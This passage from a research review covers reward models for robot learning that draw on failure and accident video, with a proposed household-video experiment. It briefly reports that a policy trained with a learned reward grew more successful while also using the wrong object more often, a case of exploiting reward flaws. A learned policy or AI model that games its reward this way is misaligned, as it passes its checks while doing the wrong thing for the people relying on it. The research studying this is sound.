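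Tian and colleagues then gave GVL examples of failures. Written descriptions of the failures hardly helped. Adding video improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding a reward for each moment of the failed run improved it by about 10% on pouring and tool use. By contrast, Thiruvenkadam and colleagues found that GVL barely changed when they gave it failures with a single score for the whole attempt. Their study used an older general model, so scoring the whole attempt rather than each moment may not explain all of the difference. Tian and colleagues also took their examples from evaluations of the same tasks, so it is unclear how well the gains would carry over to new tasks.

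Labelling the kind of failure helped in simulation. In *RoboFailAtlas*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recorded a control program's unscripted attempts and labelled 29,500 of them with what went wrong, when, and whether the robot recovered. A general model drafted the labels, and people checked some of them. The researchers trained one reward model to predict only progress and success, and another to predict the failures too. The second model's reward included penalties for predicted failures.

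Across five tasks, policies trained with those penalties succeeded 50.6% of the time, compared with about 40% for policies trained with the other reward model. Both reward models had learned from failed attempts, so the comparison isolates the effect of the extra labels and penalties. The model with penalties was slightly worse at estimating progress, which suggests that the penalties caused the improvement. A detector that outputs only a time stamp couldn't provide these penalties.

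Wang and colleagues lowered the progress labels during marked robot errors, and their model also beat an earlier progress estimator. But they changed the model's memory and output too, so the comparison doesn't show how much lowering the labels contributed.

Relabelling a failure as evidence of the intended goal seems easiest when the failure was a near miss. *Learning from Failure* (2026) describes a system that turns failed robot attempts into corrections, which it checks before using them for training. It used 55% of the frames from attempts that had strayed only slightly, and 24% from attempts that had strayed further but could still succeed. It also used 18% of the frames from attempts that could no longer succeed, although its checks should have rejected all of those frames. A spilled cup of coffee belongs in this last group.

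*EgoRecovery* (2026) describes another way to use failures. Researchers set up each failure by hand, and people then correct it. The human clips leave out the failure itself, and the robot learns only from the correction.

### Do general models understand the failures?

General models are better at judging whether a robot is failing than at identifying the kind of error, but they aren't reliable at either. In *FailSafe*, Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025) disrupted robot arms in a simulator and asked models whether each attempt was failing and what kind of error it was. GPT-4o was right about whether the attempt was failing 70% of the time and about the kind of error 20% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 62% and 14%.

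The first question was easier than it looks, because answering "failure" every time would have scored 76%, the share of attempts that failed. The second was strict, because an answer had to name the direction of the error as well as its type. A model that Lin and colleagues fine-tuned on artificial failures scored 91% and 84% on the two questions.

*I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can detect when a robot successfully completes the wrong task. The team created these failures by pairing videos of successful actions with the wrong instruction, such as telling the robot to turn a block left when it turned the block right. GPT-4o was correct 55% to 63% of the time, depending on the footage and the number of cameras, compared with 50% for guessing. A smaller model that the team trained for the task reached 91% on simulated videos and 74% on real ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B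 did about as well on the real videos without extra training.

These failures resemble procedural mistakes more than accidents, and the models are no longer current. But Liang and colleagues found a similar weakness in their 2026 tests, where none of the 27 reward models indicated when the camera had missed the decisive view. Even a model that recognised every visible spill could mislead a reward learner if it confidently scored clips in which the spill happened out of sight.

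### The missing experiment

A direct test needs ordinary household video that contains real accidents. Over several weeks, people could record themselves pouring, carrying and putting things away. Annotators would mark when each accident began and ended, what the person was trying to do, and whether their reaction showed that the result was unwanted. If 1 clip in 100 showed an accident, 20,000 clips would contain about 200.

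The researchers could then make a second training set of 2,000 clips, a tenth of them accidents, by leaving out ordinary clips. Adding clips from the Oops! dataset of Epstein and colleagues would be easier, but a detector might recognise the look of a fail compilation instead of the accident. Oops! would be better used to train the detector. No person or home in the household video should appear in both the training and test sets.

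The test should include at least two kinds of reward learner. *Look Ma, No Hands! Agent-Environment Factorization of Egocentric Videos* (2023) describes one that scores each clip from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. It was trained on 261 to 419 kitchen clips per task, so the smaller set could cover several tasks. *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans* (2022) describes one that learns from unlabelled human video how far a scene is from a goal image. Robometer would be a poor choice for the main comparison because it has already learned from failures.

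Each learner would train on these versions of the footage:

| Training footage | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| All clips | How much accidents distort the reward now |
| All clips except a random selection, matched to the detector's removals by activity and length | Whether simply having less video changes the result |
| All clips except those the detector flags | Whether automatic filtering helps |
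| Flagged clips cut at the predicted onset and marked unfinished | Whether keeping the lead-up helps |
| Flagged clips relabelled with an inferred goal | Whether the inferred goals add useful evidence |
| All clips except accidents marked by people | How much a near-perfect filter could help |

The first measure would be how often the reward agrees with people. Judges would see two moments from a new clip and choose the one they think the person in the video would have preferred, and the reward should score that moment higher. Some clips should show deliberate messes, such as smashing a piñata, and others should show people with tremors or an unsteady gait, to test whether filtering had removed evidence about either.

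Robots would then have to learn from the rewards, because offline scores may not predict how well robots perform. Across 15 combinations of reward and task, Thiruvenkadam and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.40) between ranking scores and robot success, and it could be due to chance.

Successes and accidents need separate counts, because a success rate alone doesn't show whether accidents became more common. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that training a simulated robot with Robometer's reward increased both successes and cases of using the wrong object. The wrong-object failures were 9.2 percentage points more common than with the true reward.

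The robot tests would also have to be larger than usual. Reliably detecting a decrease in the spill rate from 20% to 10% would take about 200 trials for each reward, spread over several training runs.

There would be much less reason to filter if removing the accidents that people had labelled made no difference in a test large enough to detect a useful one. A better detector wouldn't help, because the accidents wouldn't be distorting the reward enough to matter. If removing the human-labelled accidents helped but using the detector worked no better than random removal, the problem would be the detector. The result would also count against filtering if spills became rarer only because the robot attempted less, or if the reward stopped recognising unusual but deliberate actions.
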